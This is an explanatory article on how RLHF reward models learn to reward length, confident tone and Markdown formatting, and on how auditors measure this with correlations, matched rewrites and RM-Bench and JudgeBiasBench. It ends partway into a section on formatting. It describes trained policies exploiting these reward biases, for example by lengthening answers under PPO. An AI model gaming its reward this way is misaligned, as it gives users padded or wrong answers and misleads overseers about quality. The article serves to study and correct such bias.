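# How reward models absorb incidental rater cues such as length, confidence and formatting

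## From human comparisons to a reward score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, which is supposed to reflect how good the answer is. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but most people can look at two answers and pick the better one. AI developers therefore collect many such picks, train a reward model to predict them, and then train a chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces its standard form to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues.

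Good answers are often longer, better laid out or more confident in tone than bad ones. A reward model can learn to score answers higher for these features themselves, and a language model trained on those scores will then produce them whether or not they help. Finding and removing this effect requires knowing how a comparison becomes a score and what information is lost in the process.

### One preference pair

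*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks why leaves change color in autumn. Answer A opens with "Sure!", runs to several paragraphs with key phrases in bold, and invents an "autumn hormone" that turns leaves red. Answer B correctly explains in two plain sentences that trees stop making chlorophyll as the days shorten, and other pigments become visible. Suppose a careful rater picks B. The prompt, the two answers and a label recording that choice make up one preference pair.

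Developers gather such pairs in bulk. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs, and two contractors agreed on a pair about 73% of the time. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that raters often mark their preference on a graded scale, from "A much better" to "B much better", and that developers commonly reduce the mark to a plain A or B before training. He adds that the chosen answer need only be better than the alternative, so both may be wrong.

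The reward model that learns from these pairs is usually itself a language model, with a new final layer that outputs one number once the model has read the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer. To connect the numbers with the choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The rule is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

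The logistic function σ turns any score gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5. A gap of 1.0 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, and a gap of 2.0 gives about 0.88. The score gap is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A, so each extra point multiplies those odds by about 2.7.

Adding the same constant to every answer's score for a prompt changes no preference probability, so only the gaps between scores matter. A score of −3 is neither good nor bad on its own. Shinoda and colleagues scored the autumn answers with FsfairX, a publicly available reward model, and got −3.0312 for the false answer and −3.0468 for the true one. The gap of 0.0156 corresponds to a probability of 0.504 that the false answer is preferred. The two scores are nearly equal, but the false answer still ranks first, and many uses of a reward model depend only on the ranking.

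Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the raters' choices. For each pair, it computes a loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and changes the model's parameters to lower it. If the chosen answer leads by 1.0, the loss is 0.31. If it trails by 1.0, the loss is 1.31, and the correction is nearly three times as strong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences. Each correction raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, whatever the rater's reason for choosing it.

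### What the label leaves out

A label with two possible values can carry at most one bit of information, and in practice it carries less because raters make mistakes. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) measures this using data from an older perception experiment, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, each time picking the one closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Judging bars is much simpler than judging essays, so these figures do not transfer directly to preference labels for chatbots. But those labels also lose the margin between two responses wherever developers record only which one won.

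The label also doesn't record why the rater chose an answer. A rater who picked the plain answer about leaves may have noticed that the hormone was made up, liked the brevity, or been put off by "Sure!", and the label would be the same in each case. Working out which part of an answer earned the reward is a problem of credit assignment, and a whole-answer comparison leaves it entirely to the learner. Hosking and Blunsom (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, similarly object that it is unclear which properties of an answer a single preference score captures.

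Raters can give more detailed feedback than a choice between whole answers. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark irrelevant spans, false or unverifiable sentences, and missing information. This took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing whole answers, and annotators agreed more on each kind of error than on overall preference. Whole-answer comparison is still common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, attributes this to the method's simplicity and its fit with Bradley–Terry-type models.

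### From the score to the language model

The simplest use of a finished reward model is best-of-N sampling. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model itself unchanged, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies his book. A developer can also fine-tune the language model on the highest-scoring answers, a method called rejection sampling.

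Reinforcement learning changes the language model directly. In this setting the model is called the policy. It writes answers, receives their scores, and shifts its parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The InstructGPT team used an algorithm named PPO for this. A more recent alternative, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. (Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the preference pairs themselves, most often by a method called direct preference optimization.)

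Left alone, a policy would chase the score wherever it led, including into text unlike anything the raters ever judged. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the version that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used to train a summarizer, the policy maximizes

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

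where π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy writes answer y to prompt x, π₀(y | x) is the same probability under the starting model, and β sets the price of drift. With β at 0.02, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start pays a penalty of about 0.05. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and so the term goes by the name of KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for it: it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model was trained.

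### Incidental cues

An incidental cue is a feature that raises an answer's score without making it a better answer to the request. Many are easy to count. Shinoda and colleagues, for example, count characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold-text markers and the share of words that an answer repeats from the question.

The definition includes the words "for the request at hand" because the same feature can matter for one request and be incidental to another. Numbered steps help someone assembling a shelf but not someone who asked for words of condolence. Lambert cites a prompt that asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The first letter of each sentence is part of what makes an answer to that prompt good, but it is incidental for nearly every other prompt. The relevance of length also depends on the request, though this is less obvious.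 Stiennon and colleagues observe that either a longer or a shorter summary might be better, depending on how the reader wants to trade conciseness against coverage. They kept only posts whose reference summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long so that length would interfere less.

A reward model should therefore not ignore length altogether. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) aims for length to make no difference to the reward when correctness stays the same, and explicitly does not aim for "global length neutrality". *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) states the general condition more formally. It calls a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are known. This definition is relative to a particular collection of answers, so a feature may be spurious in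 one test set and informative in another. It may also count a feature such as length as relevant even where part of its effect on the score is undeserved, because length can accompany real quality in several ways at once.

### Where a cue gains weight

A cue can gain influence when raters judge responses, when the reward model is fitted, or when the policy is trained. These steps follow Casper and colleagues, who use them to sort the problems of RLHF.

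Raters may simply like the cue. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a labeler who rewards confidence in a wrong answer, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites several studies in which ratings followed features that nobody had asked the raters to judge. Random mistakes do little lasting damage because they tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs. But Casper and colleagues warn that raters' mistakes can be correlated, for instance when the same instructions push all of them toward the same evasive answers. Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias, so a reward model that fits the labels correctly learns the bias too.

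The rater is now often an AI model. According to *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced human labels about harmlessness with those of a model that compared answers using a written list of principles. Later work extended the idea to other kinds of preference. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) replaces human judgement with grades from a large language model, which scores every answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. Cost explains much of the shift. According to the chapter on synthetic data in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a human preference label costs a dollar or more as of 2026, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. The mix of human and AI labels behind the newest commercial models is not public.

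Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. This seems to understate human bias, since Hosking and Blunsom found that an assertive tone skews how many factual errors annotators perceive. AI bias matters more in practice, because a single AI judge may label an entire dataset, and any bias it has then affects every pair. Reward models can also serve as raters for the next round of training. Shinoda and colleagues scored five answers per prompt with a reward model and used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a new preference pair, so a cue the reward model has absorbed can pass into the new data.

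Fitting a reward model can add weight to a cue even if the raters care only about quality. If the better answer in every pair is also the longer one, a model that scores quality and a model that counts words will both predict every label, and the Bradley–Terry loss does not favor the first. Real datasets are less extreme, but Lamparth and colleagues stress that many reward functions can explain the same preference data and that a larger sample does not remove the ambiguity. Pairs in which the better answer is not the longer one would help.

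Credit can also be misassigned when the policy is trained. Wu and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the whole reward arrives at the final token, so the algorithm has to spread one number over everything the policy wrote. Optimization also magnifies any bias the reward model already has. Best-of-N is the simplest example. If four sampled answers are equally good and each has an even chance of containing the cue, a reward model that scores the cue even slightly higher will return an answer with the cue 15 times out of 16. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, Lamparth and colleagues give the ideal end point: the policy writes each answer with its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), up to a constant. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and differ only in a cue that adds 0.1 points to the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 0.1 points means that raters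 prefer the answer with the cue 52.5% to 47.5%, which hardly anyone would notice in a sample of labels. With β at 0.02, as in one of Lamparth and colleagues' experiments, the ideal policy would write the answer with the cue about 148 times as often as the one without it. Actual training runs stop short of that ideal by an amount that depends on the algorithm and how long it runs.

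## Measuring how much a reward model pays for a cue

A cue worth a tenth of a point is nearly impossible to spot by reading answers next to their scores. An auditor instead runs the reward model on a fixed set of answers, the audit data, and checks how the scores change with the cue. Four common methods, from weakest to strongest, are correlation over all the answers, correlation among answers to the same prompt, matched pairs, and test sets that cross style with correctness. The correlations need only scores and a way to count the cue, but the other two methods usually need specially written answers. None of the four establishes whether raters have the same bias or how the reward model scores a trained policy's answers.

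### Correlation over all answers

The quickest check is to score a few thousand answers and correlate the scores with length. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) does this with 4,000 outputs of a fine-tuned language model and presents the strong upward trend as a sign of length bias. Fein and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and score for one 8-billion-parameter reward model.

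Such a figure mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers. Suppose a reward model scores four answers as follows.

| Prompt | Length of answer (words) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Short-answer question | 50 | 1.0 |
| Short-answer question | 100 | 0.8 |
| Essay | 400 | 3.0 |
| Essay | 500 | 2.8 |

On each prompt the shorter answer scores higher, so best-of-N sampling with this reward model would return the shorter answer for both prompts. Across all four answers, however, the correlation between length and score is +0.95, and a fitted line rises by half a point for every extra 100 words. This correlation is positive only because the essay prompt gets both longer answers and higher scores than the other prompt.

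The high level of the essay scores may also be an accident of training. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that Bradley–Terry training does not determine any constant added to all of a prompt's scores. Subtracting 2 from both essay scores leaves the reward model's preferences unchanged but lowers the pooled correlation from +0.95 to −0.20.

Pooled scores do matter when a developer filters a dataset with many prompts by keeping the top-scoring 30%. This compares scores across prompts, so the essays in the example would displace the short answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts were useful for this kind of filtering. When they subtracted from each score the average for other answers to the same prompt, the helpfulness of the selected answers fell for all six main reward models they tested, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0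 to 4. So it makes sense to remove prompt averages when measuring a cue and to keep them when filtering data.

Real data can be as misleading as the toy example. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), AI judges rated 1,200 responses for sycophancy. The ratings had a pooled correlation of +0.18 with length, but within prompt categories the correlation ranged from +0.55 to −0.16. The negative value came from a category where the most flattering responses were short and effusive. These were sycophancy ratings, not rewards, but an auditor who saw only the pooled correlation would have missed both extremes.

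### Correlation among answers to one prompt

The remedy is to subtract each prompt's average score from its scores, do the same for the lengths, and correlate what remains. Subtracting the average removes any constant that training left undetermined for a prompt. In the example, the resulting correlation is −0.95.

*PIKA* (2025) shows how far the two views can differ on a dataset of 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The pooled correlation between length and reward was 0.31, but the longest answer was preferred for only 30.8% of prompts. The paper concludes that length was not the dominant factor, which seems fair. However, the longest of five answers would win only about 20% of the time if length were unrelated to the reward, so something associated with length was raising it.

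Longer answers to the same prompt may score higher because they contain more of what the user needed, and a correlation between length and reward cannot separate that from the effect of length itself. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an auditor who wants to know how a reward model responds to positive or negative sentiment. If the negative answers in the audit data also have more typos and sloppier formatting, the difference in average scores includes the effects of all three, so it can be large even when the reward model ignores sentiment. More data of the same kind will not fix this. The auditor can adjust for typos and formatting in a regression, but only after thinking to record them.

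### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two versions of an answer that differ in one cue and, as far as possible, in nothing else. The average score gap over many pairs estimates the cue weight, which is how much the cue shifts the log-odds of preference when quality is held fixed.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how a reward model scored answers about Schrödinger's cat. A one-sentence answer that wrongly named quantum entanglement as the idea behind the cat scored 4.47. Adding a closing remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the score by 0.19, to 4.66. Correcting "entanglement" to "superposition", without the remark, raised it by 0.01, to 4.48.

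Writing thousands of such pairs by hand is slow, so auditors usually have a language model rewrite existing answers. A typical instruction from Reber and colleagues is "Rewrite this response to express negative sentiment and change nothing else." The language model often changes other things anyway. GPT-4o, which they used, corrected typos in nearly every answer, whatever it was supposed to change. To check for such side effects, they reversed the sentiment of each answer and then reversed it back. The rewards did not return to their original distribution, so the rewrites had changed more than sentiment.

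Their correction compares the first rewrite with the second instead of with the original. Suppose an answer with typos scores 1.0, the cue adds 0.3 and clean spelling adds 0.5. The first rewrite adds the cue and fixes the spelling, so it scores 1.8. The second removes the cue but keeps the clean spelling, so it scores 1.5. The difference between the two rewrites is 0.3, which is the correct effect of the cue, while the difference between the original and the first rewrite is 0.8 because it also includes the effect of the spelling.

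Reber and colleagues prove that rewriting twice works under two assumptions: the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they add to the reward without interacting with the cue. Typo correction fits the first assumption well. Length probably doesn't, because a rewriter has to add content to lengthen an answer and remove content to shorten it, and rewriting twice would not cancel those changes. For verbosity and emoji, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) instead subtract the change that a matched control rewrite produces, in *BiasReducer*.

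An audit should also report whether the cue was added to answers that lacked it or removed from answers that had it, because Reber and colleagues found that the two effects can differ substantially.

### RM-Bench

Matched pairs give the price of a cue but do not show whether it is high enough to make a wrong answer beat a right one. RM-Bench tests this directly. It has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. For mathematics and code, Liu, Yao and colleagues sampled many answers from GPT-4o and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For chat they had factual errors inserted into good answers, and human annotators checked the results. (In the safety prompts, the "correct" answer is to refuse a harmful request or to help with a harmless one.)

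GPT-4o's answers were long and formatted in Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. The researchers had GPT-4o strip the Markdown to make a long plain version, then summarize the plain version to make a short one. Pairing each of the three correct versions with each of the three incorrect versions gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| | Incorrect: short | Incorrect: long, plain | Incorrect: long, Markdown |
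|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: long, plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: long, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the Easy condition, style favors the correct answer; in the Hard condition, it favors the incorrect one; and in the Normal condition, the styles match. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy in each. Of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy, with 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Its Hard accuracy in mathematics was 28.4%, so it usually scored the incorrect solution higher when style favored it.

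Some newer models do far better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 97.0%, 95.0% and 86.5% for a model of the same size trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, and 93.5% on Hard for an experimental version with more data. But the old pattern returned when Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a new reward model on a widely used public dataset. It scored 87.6%, 70.6% and 42.4%. *Open Rubric System* (2026) and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) also use RM-Bench.

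A judge can score low on Hard because it strongly favors style or because it has trouble telling correct answers from wrong ones. Log-odds roughly separate these two causes. The log-odds of a correct choice in the Normal condition measure discriminability, which is how well a judge tells the better answer from the worse one, apart from any preference for a cue. Half the difference between the Easy and Hard log-odds estimates the cue weight of style. The table applies this method to four reward models, and to one of them again after a length correction that Shinoda and colleagues tested.

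| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Discriminability | Cue weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained by Wang and colleagues | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| FsfairX | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| FsfairX with length correction | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 1.1 | −0.5 |

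*Skywork-Reward-V2* attributes the model's steadier scores to less biased representations of preference. By this arithmetic, most of the model's gain on Hard came from better discrimination. If the cue weight had stayed at 1.1 while discriminability rose to 2.9, Hard accuracy would still have reached about 86%. The conversion is approximate because it pools four kinds of task and assumes style shifts every comparison equally.

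The last row shows that Hard accuracy alone is not enough to judge a fix. The correction raised Hard accuracy by 30 points but lowered Easy accuracy by nearly as much, because the reward model went from rewarding style too much to penalizing it.

RM-Bench's short answers are also a weakness. In chat they average 40 tokens, while the long plain incorrect answers average 406. A user might learn more from a 400-token answer with one error than from a 40-token summary, so some choices counted as failures on the Hard chat comparisons may be defensible. And because no short version uses Markdown, the test cannot fully separate the effects of length and formatting.

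### JudgeBiasBench

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to 12 kinds of bias in a test set called JudgeBiasBench. Nine of them, including length, formatting, assertiveness, flattery and citations of authority, apply to reward models. The other three concern the order or framing of a comparison, so they don't apply to a model that scores one answer at a time.

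The researchers started with 500 human-labeled pairs for each bias. For most cues, a language model weakened the cue in the better answer and added it to the worse one. A stronger language model then judged each new pair, and the researchers discarded the pairs where it disagreed with the original human choice. For cues other than length, they used only pairs where the worse answer was at most twice as long as the better one.

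The main measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is the share of originally correct judgments that become wrong after the edit. Excluding judgments that were already wrong before the edit helps separate bias from other errors. For example, a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 may be making an arithmetic mistake rather than responding to a cue.

The seven reward models tested had bias sensitivity rates from 11.4% to 26.6%. Accuracy on the unedited pairs did not predict these rates well. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B were almost equally accurate, at 83.1% and 83.0%, but their rates were 23.3% and 11.4%. Comparing raw points across reward models can also mislead. The edits cut the better answer's average lead from 1.44 to 0.92 points for the RB2 model and from 9.15 to 8.54 points for the Skywork model. The Skywork model's lead fell by slightly more points,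 but by only 7%, compared with 36% for the RB2 model.

Even the lower rate probably overstates the bias. After the edits, 288 of the Skywork model's correct judgments became wrong, but 243 wrong ones became correct, nearly half of its original errors. Edits meant to favor the worse answer should rarely correct a judgment, so the rewriting must have changed other things that affect the score. The bias sensitivity rate includes only the changes for the worse. The model's net loss was 45 correct judgments out of 3,004, compared with 457 for the model with the highest rate, so the difference between the two models is real.

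The filter can remove pairs that it should keep. For the gender and race tests, the researchers only put a short phrase such as "I am a woman" in front of the better answer. Adding such a phrase can hardly reverse which answer is better, yet the filter removed 173 of the 500 gender pairs and 203 of the 500 race pairs. Many of these removals must reflect disagreement with the original human labels or a bias in the language model that did the checking. If that language model has the same bias as the reward model under test, the filter will tend to remove the pairs that would have exposed the bias.

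### Pairs from human votes

Liu, Miao and colleagues built their Arena-StyleConflict test without rewriting any answers. They started with a public collection of about 140,000 votes in which people compared two chatbot answers. From these they kept 1,000 English pairs in which the rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the chosen one and had at least as much Markdown.

Five public reward models agreed with the voters on 32.8% of these pairs on average. They averaged 52.5% on RM-Bench Hard and 67.0% on the seven JudgeBiasBench tests of surface style. InternLM2-7B ranked first of the five on the human votes and last on JudgeBiasBench, so one test cannot substitute for the others.

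An accuracy below 50% is weaker evidence against a reward model here than on RM-Bench, because the researchers selected the pairs by how people voted. Suppose 60 of 100 voters choose the longer answer for some kind of pair. A reward model that has learned this correctly will score the longer answer higher every time. The test includes only the 40 votes for the shorter answer, so the reward model gets all of them wrong. The test would also need pairs in which voters chose the longer answer, for comparison.

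Shinoda and colleagues make this kind of two-sided comparison with RewardBench, an older collection of labeled pairs. One small reward model, GRM, was right on 89.9% of pairs in which the better answer was longer and 89.3% of those in which it was shorter, so it appears to have no length bias. On RM-Bench, however, the same model scored 86.7% on Easy and 45.7% on Hard. RM-Bench varies formatting as well as length, which may explain part of the difference. The RewardBench pairs with a shorter correct answer are also probably easier to judge, and splitting existing pairs by length doesn't control for difficulty.

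## Length and formatting in reward scores

Researchers have studied length more than any other incidental cue. In 2023 two groups reported that reward models gave longer answers higher scores, and that language models trained on those scores wrote longer answers. Several leading reward models now penalize extra length on at least one test. Results for formatting are less uniform. One reward model may give higher scores to answers with lists and lower scores to answers with emojis, while neither affects another model's scores.

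### Length in 2023

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and policies on three datasets of paired answers. WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons of long answers to general questions, labeled by people. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, labeled by which answer got more upvotes on Stack Exchange. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chat replies and no rater. A language model wrote one reply under a prompt for good answers and the other under a prompt for bad ones, and the first is labeled as better. Training with PPO raised the average length of answers from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

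The researchers measured how much of the gain in reward came from this growth by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each bin. If training only shifts answers into the longer, higher-scoring bins, the average reward rises but the within-bin gain is zero. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82 and the within-bin gain was 0.02, about 2% of the total. The within-bin share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, so longer answers explain slightly less than half of the gain on Stack. The paper's claim that length drove most of the improvement therefore holds in two of its three settings. Answers on Stack were already close to the length limit before training, which probably left less reward to gain from making them longer.

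The WebGPT figure is also less reliable than it looks, because answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few length bins contained both. A second run with three times the KL penalty kept the average length at 120 tokens. The total reward gain was much smaller in that run, and 15% of it came from gains within length bins.

Singhal and colleagues next replaced the reward model with a formula that uses only length:

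R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

The formula peaks at a target length L, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT. At that setting, a 78-token answer earns 0.5 and a 156-token answer earns 1. A panel of simulated annotators, built from commercial language models, compared the resulting answers with the starting model's. The table also includes a baseline that uses no reinforcement learning and takes the longest of eight answers from the starting model.

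| Setting | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230 tokens) | 56% (118 tokens) | 48% (141 tokens) |
| Stack | 58% (257 tokens) | 59% (252 tokens) | 57% (249 tokens) |
| RLCD | 63% (94 tokens) | 64% (98 tokens) | 52% (117 tokens) |

The length-only formula did about as well as the learned reward models, which suggests that the learned models did little beyond encouraging longer answers. But this doesn't mean the annotators judged answers by length alone. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers gave longer text than training with the formula, but won no more than about half of its comparisons with the starting model. Training for length must therefore have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty caused this change by discouraging repetition and rambling, which left fuller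 description as the easier way to lengthen an answer. Without the penalty, the length-only win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

The reward models' scores followed length closely. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The preference for length was much weaker in the labels, where the longer answer was preferred in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs. A reward model that detected only length would have a correlation of 1 even if it gave each extra word only the tiny bonus that the labels justify. A high correlation can therefore result from a poor ability to tell better answers from worse ones as well as from a large weight on length, and the WebGPT reward model agreed with only 61.5% of the labels on held-out pairs.

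Reward models also seem to have learned length at the expense of other features during training. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores for every training pair over several passes through the data. Most gaps stayed near zero. When the reward model scored one answer much higher than the other, that answer was usually the longer one, whether or not raters had chosen it. They suggest that a small set of easy pairs, in which length predicts the label, had an outsized influence on what the reward model learned.

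The correlations in *Loose lips sink ships* are lower. Its reward models learned from Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, and the rank correlation between length and score was 0.39, 0.26 and 0.18 in setups based on the language models BLOOMZ, LLaMA and Alpaca. After PPO training, answers to prompts from the same dataset were 2%, 7% and 34% longer, respectively. The setup with the weakest correlation had by far the most growth, so the correlation was a poor predictor of how much training would lengthen answers. Extra length did not help in one of the paper's summarization experiments. The summarizer's outputs averaged 220 tokens without a KL penalty and 51 with it, and GPT-4 judged the short summaries better 58% of the time.

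### Padded solutions in 2026

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. One dates from 2023 and is built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The other four are more recent, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from the Allen Institute for AI. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers took one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem. The Llama model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, with more explanation and the same final answer. The original correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the lengthened ones 477.

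Each reward model had to score the correct solution above the incorrect one. A reward model that ignored length would be equally accurate with the concise and the verbose version. The last column shows the change in accuracy in log-odds, a rough cue weight for the added 300 words.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +1.7 |
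| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −0.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −0.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −0.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −1.2 |

DeBERTa showed the familiar bias toward longer solutions. It could not distinguish right from wrong solutions when they were about equally long, but it usually picked the right one when it was much longer. The four newer models favored concise solutions instead. AllenAI's model preferred the wrong solution in 19% of cases when the right one was concise and in 44% when it was verbose.

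Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. Benchmarks may also contribute. *UNMASK* (2026), a method that searches datasets for features that predict the label, found that length and formatting are mostly signs of a rejected answer in one part of RewardBench2, a common test for reward models. A reward model can gain accuracy there simply by penalizing length, so developers who select models by such scores may favor models that overcorrect.

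Some of the penalty for length may be justified, since few people want 477 words on a grade-school problem and a rewriter that adds steps can add mistakes. But padding alone is a poor reason to prefer a solution with the wrong answer.

On math problems, the newer models give lower scores to solutions that someone has deliberately padded, but they nearly ignore ordinary variation in length. In another experiment, Fein and colleagues had a small language model write 64 answers to each prompt and correlated length with score among those answers. On GSM8K, the correlations were between −0.02 and +0.03 for the four newer models and +0.30 for DeBERTa. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the Skywork models gave slightly higher scores to longer answers, with correlations from +0.07 to +0.13, while AllenAI's correlation was −0.06. AllenAI's model has the largest penalty for verbose solutions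 in the table, even though its pooled correlation between length and score, mentioned earlier, was 0.37.

Even the direction of the bias can change with the test. On RM-Bench, Skywork-Llama-8B still favored long, formatted answers. The two tests differ in formatting, and RM-Bench's short answers are summaries that leave things out, whereas a concise GSM8K solution is complete.

### Length as a sign of information

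Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that judges favor longer answers mainly because those answers contain more information. They model an answer's perceived quality as the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability is the probability that the rater accepts the answer for reasons unrelated to length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer given the prompt, which they estimate with a form of entropy that does not increase when text repeats.

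Their main experiments used GPT-4 both to write answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts and to judge them. When they pasted three copies of an answer together, tripling its length without adding information, GPT-4 preferred the original. It also preferred the original to answers filled with broad, unrelated detail. When the prompt asked for detail, GPT-4 preferred the new answers to the originals 66% of the time, and when the prompt asked for brevity, it did so only 16% of the time. A group of 25 researchers and technology professionals compared the same answers and preferred the detailed ones to the originals 62% of the time and the brief ones 11% of the time.

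As a judge, GPT-4 preferred longer answers only up to a point. Hu and colleagues generated answers in five length ranges and compared each set with ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. The win rate rose from 21% for answers averaging 146 words to 47% at 355, 63% at 541 and 71% at 708, then fell to 67% at 913. If GPT-4 had simply added a fixed bonus for each word, the win rate would have kept rising.

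Ten reward models from around 2024 all scored detailed answers above ordinary ones and ordinary ones above brief ones. In nine of the ten, scores rose more from brief to ordinary answers than from ordinary to detailed ones. This could be because each added paragraph contained less that was new and useful, or because the models gave a length bonus that levels off.

The theory is hard to prove wrong because desirability has no measure apart from the judge's reaction. Whenever a longer answer loses, its loss can be explained as a drop in desirability, which is how Hu and colleagues explain the decline at 913 words. Their measure of information also rises with word count in ordinary answers, so most of their comparisons vary both at once. Repeated text is the exception, but a judge with a real length bias might still reject it because repetition is such an obvious defect.

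When Hu and colleagues chose reference answers from the same length range as the detailed answers, the detailed answers' win rate dropped from 66% to 55% with GPT-4 as judge and from 62% to 56% with human judges. Much of their lead therefore depended on being longer than the reference answers. But the longer reference answers also contained more information, so GPT-4 and the human judges may have been responding to length or to information.

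The GSM8K results are more helpful because correctness is known and the rewrite changes only the explanation. DeBERTa could not distinguish a correct solution from an incorrect one of similar length, so its scores probably did not reflect the value of the added explanation. Length, or another superficial feature such as the number of steps, better explains its behavior. The newer models lowered their scores when explanation was added, which would not happen if they rewarded only information.

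Some of the weight reward models give to length is legitimate. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer. An auditor should therefore test padding, which adds words but no content, separately from added detail.

### Bold type, lists and emojis

The broadest comparison of formatting patterns is in *From Lists to Emojis*, by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025). They looked at length, bold type, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. They first counted how often each pattern appeared in preferred and rejected answers.

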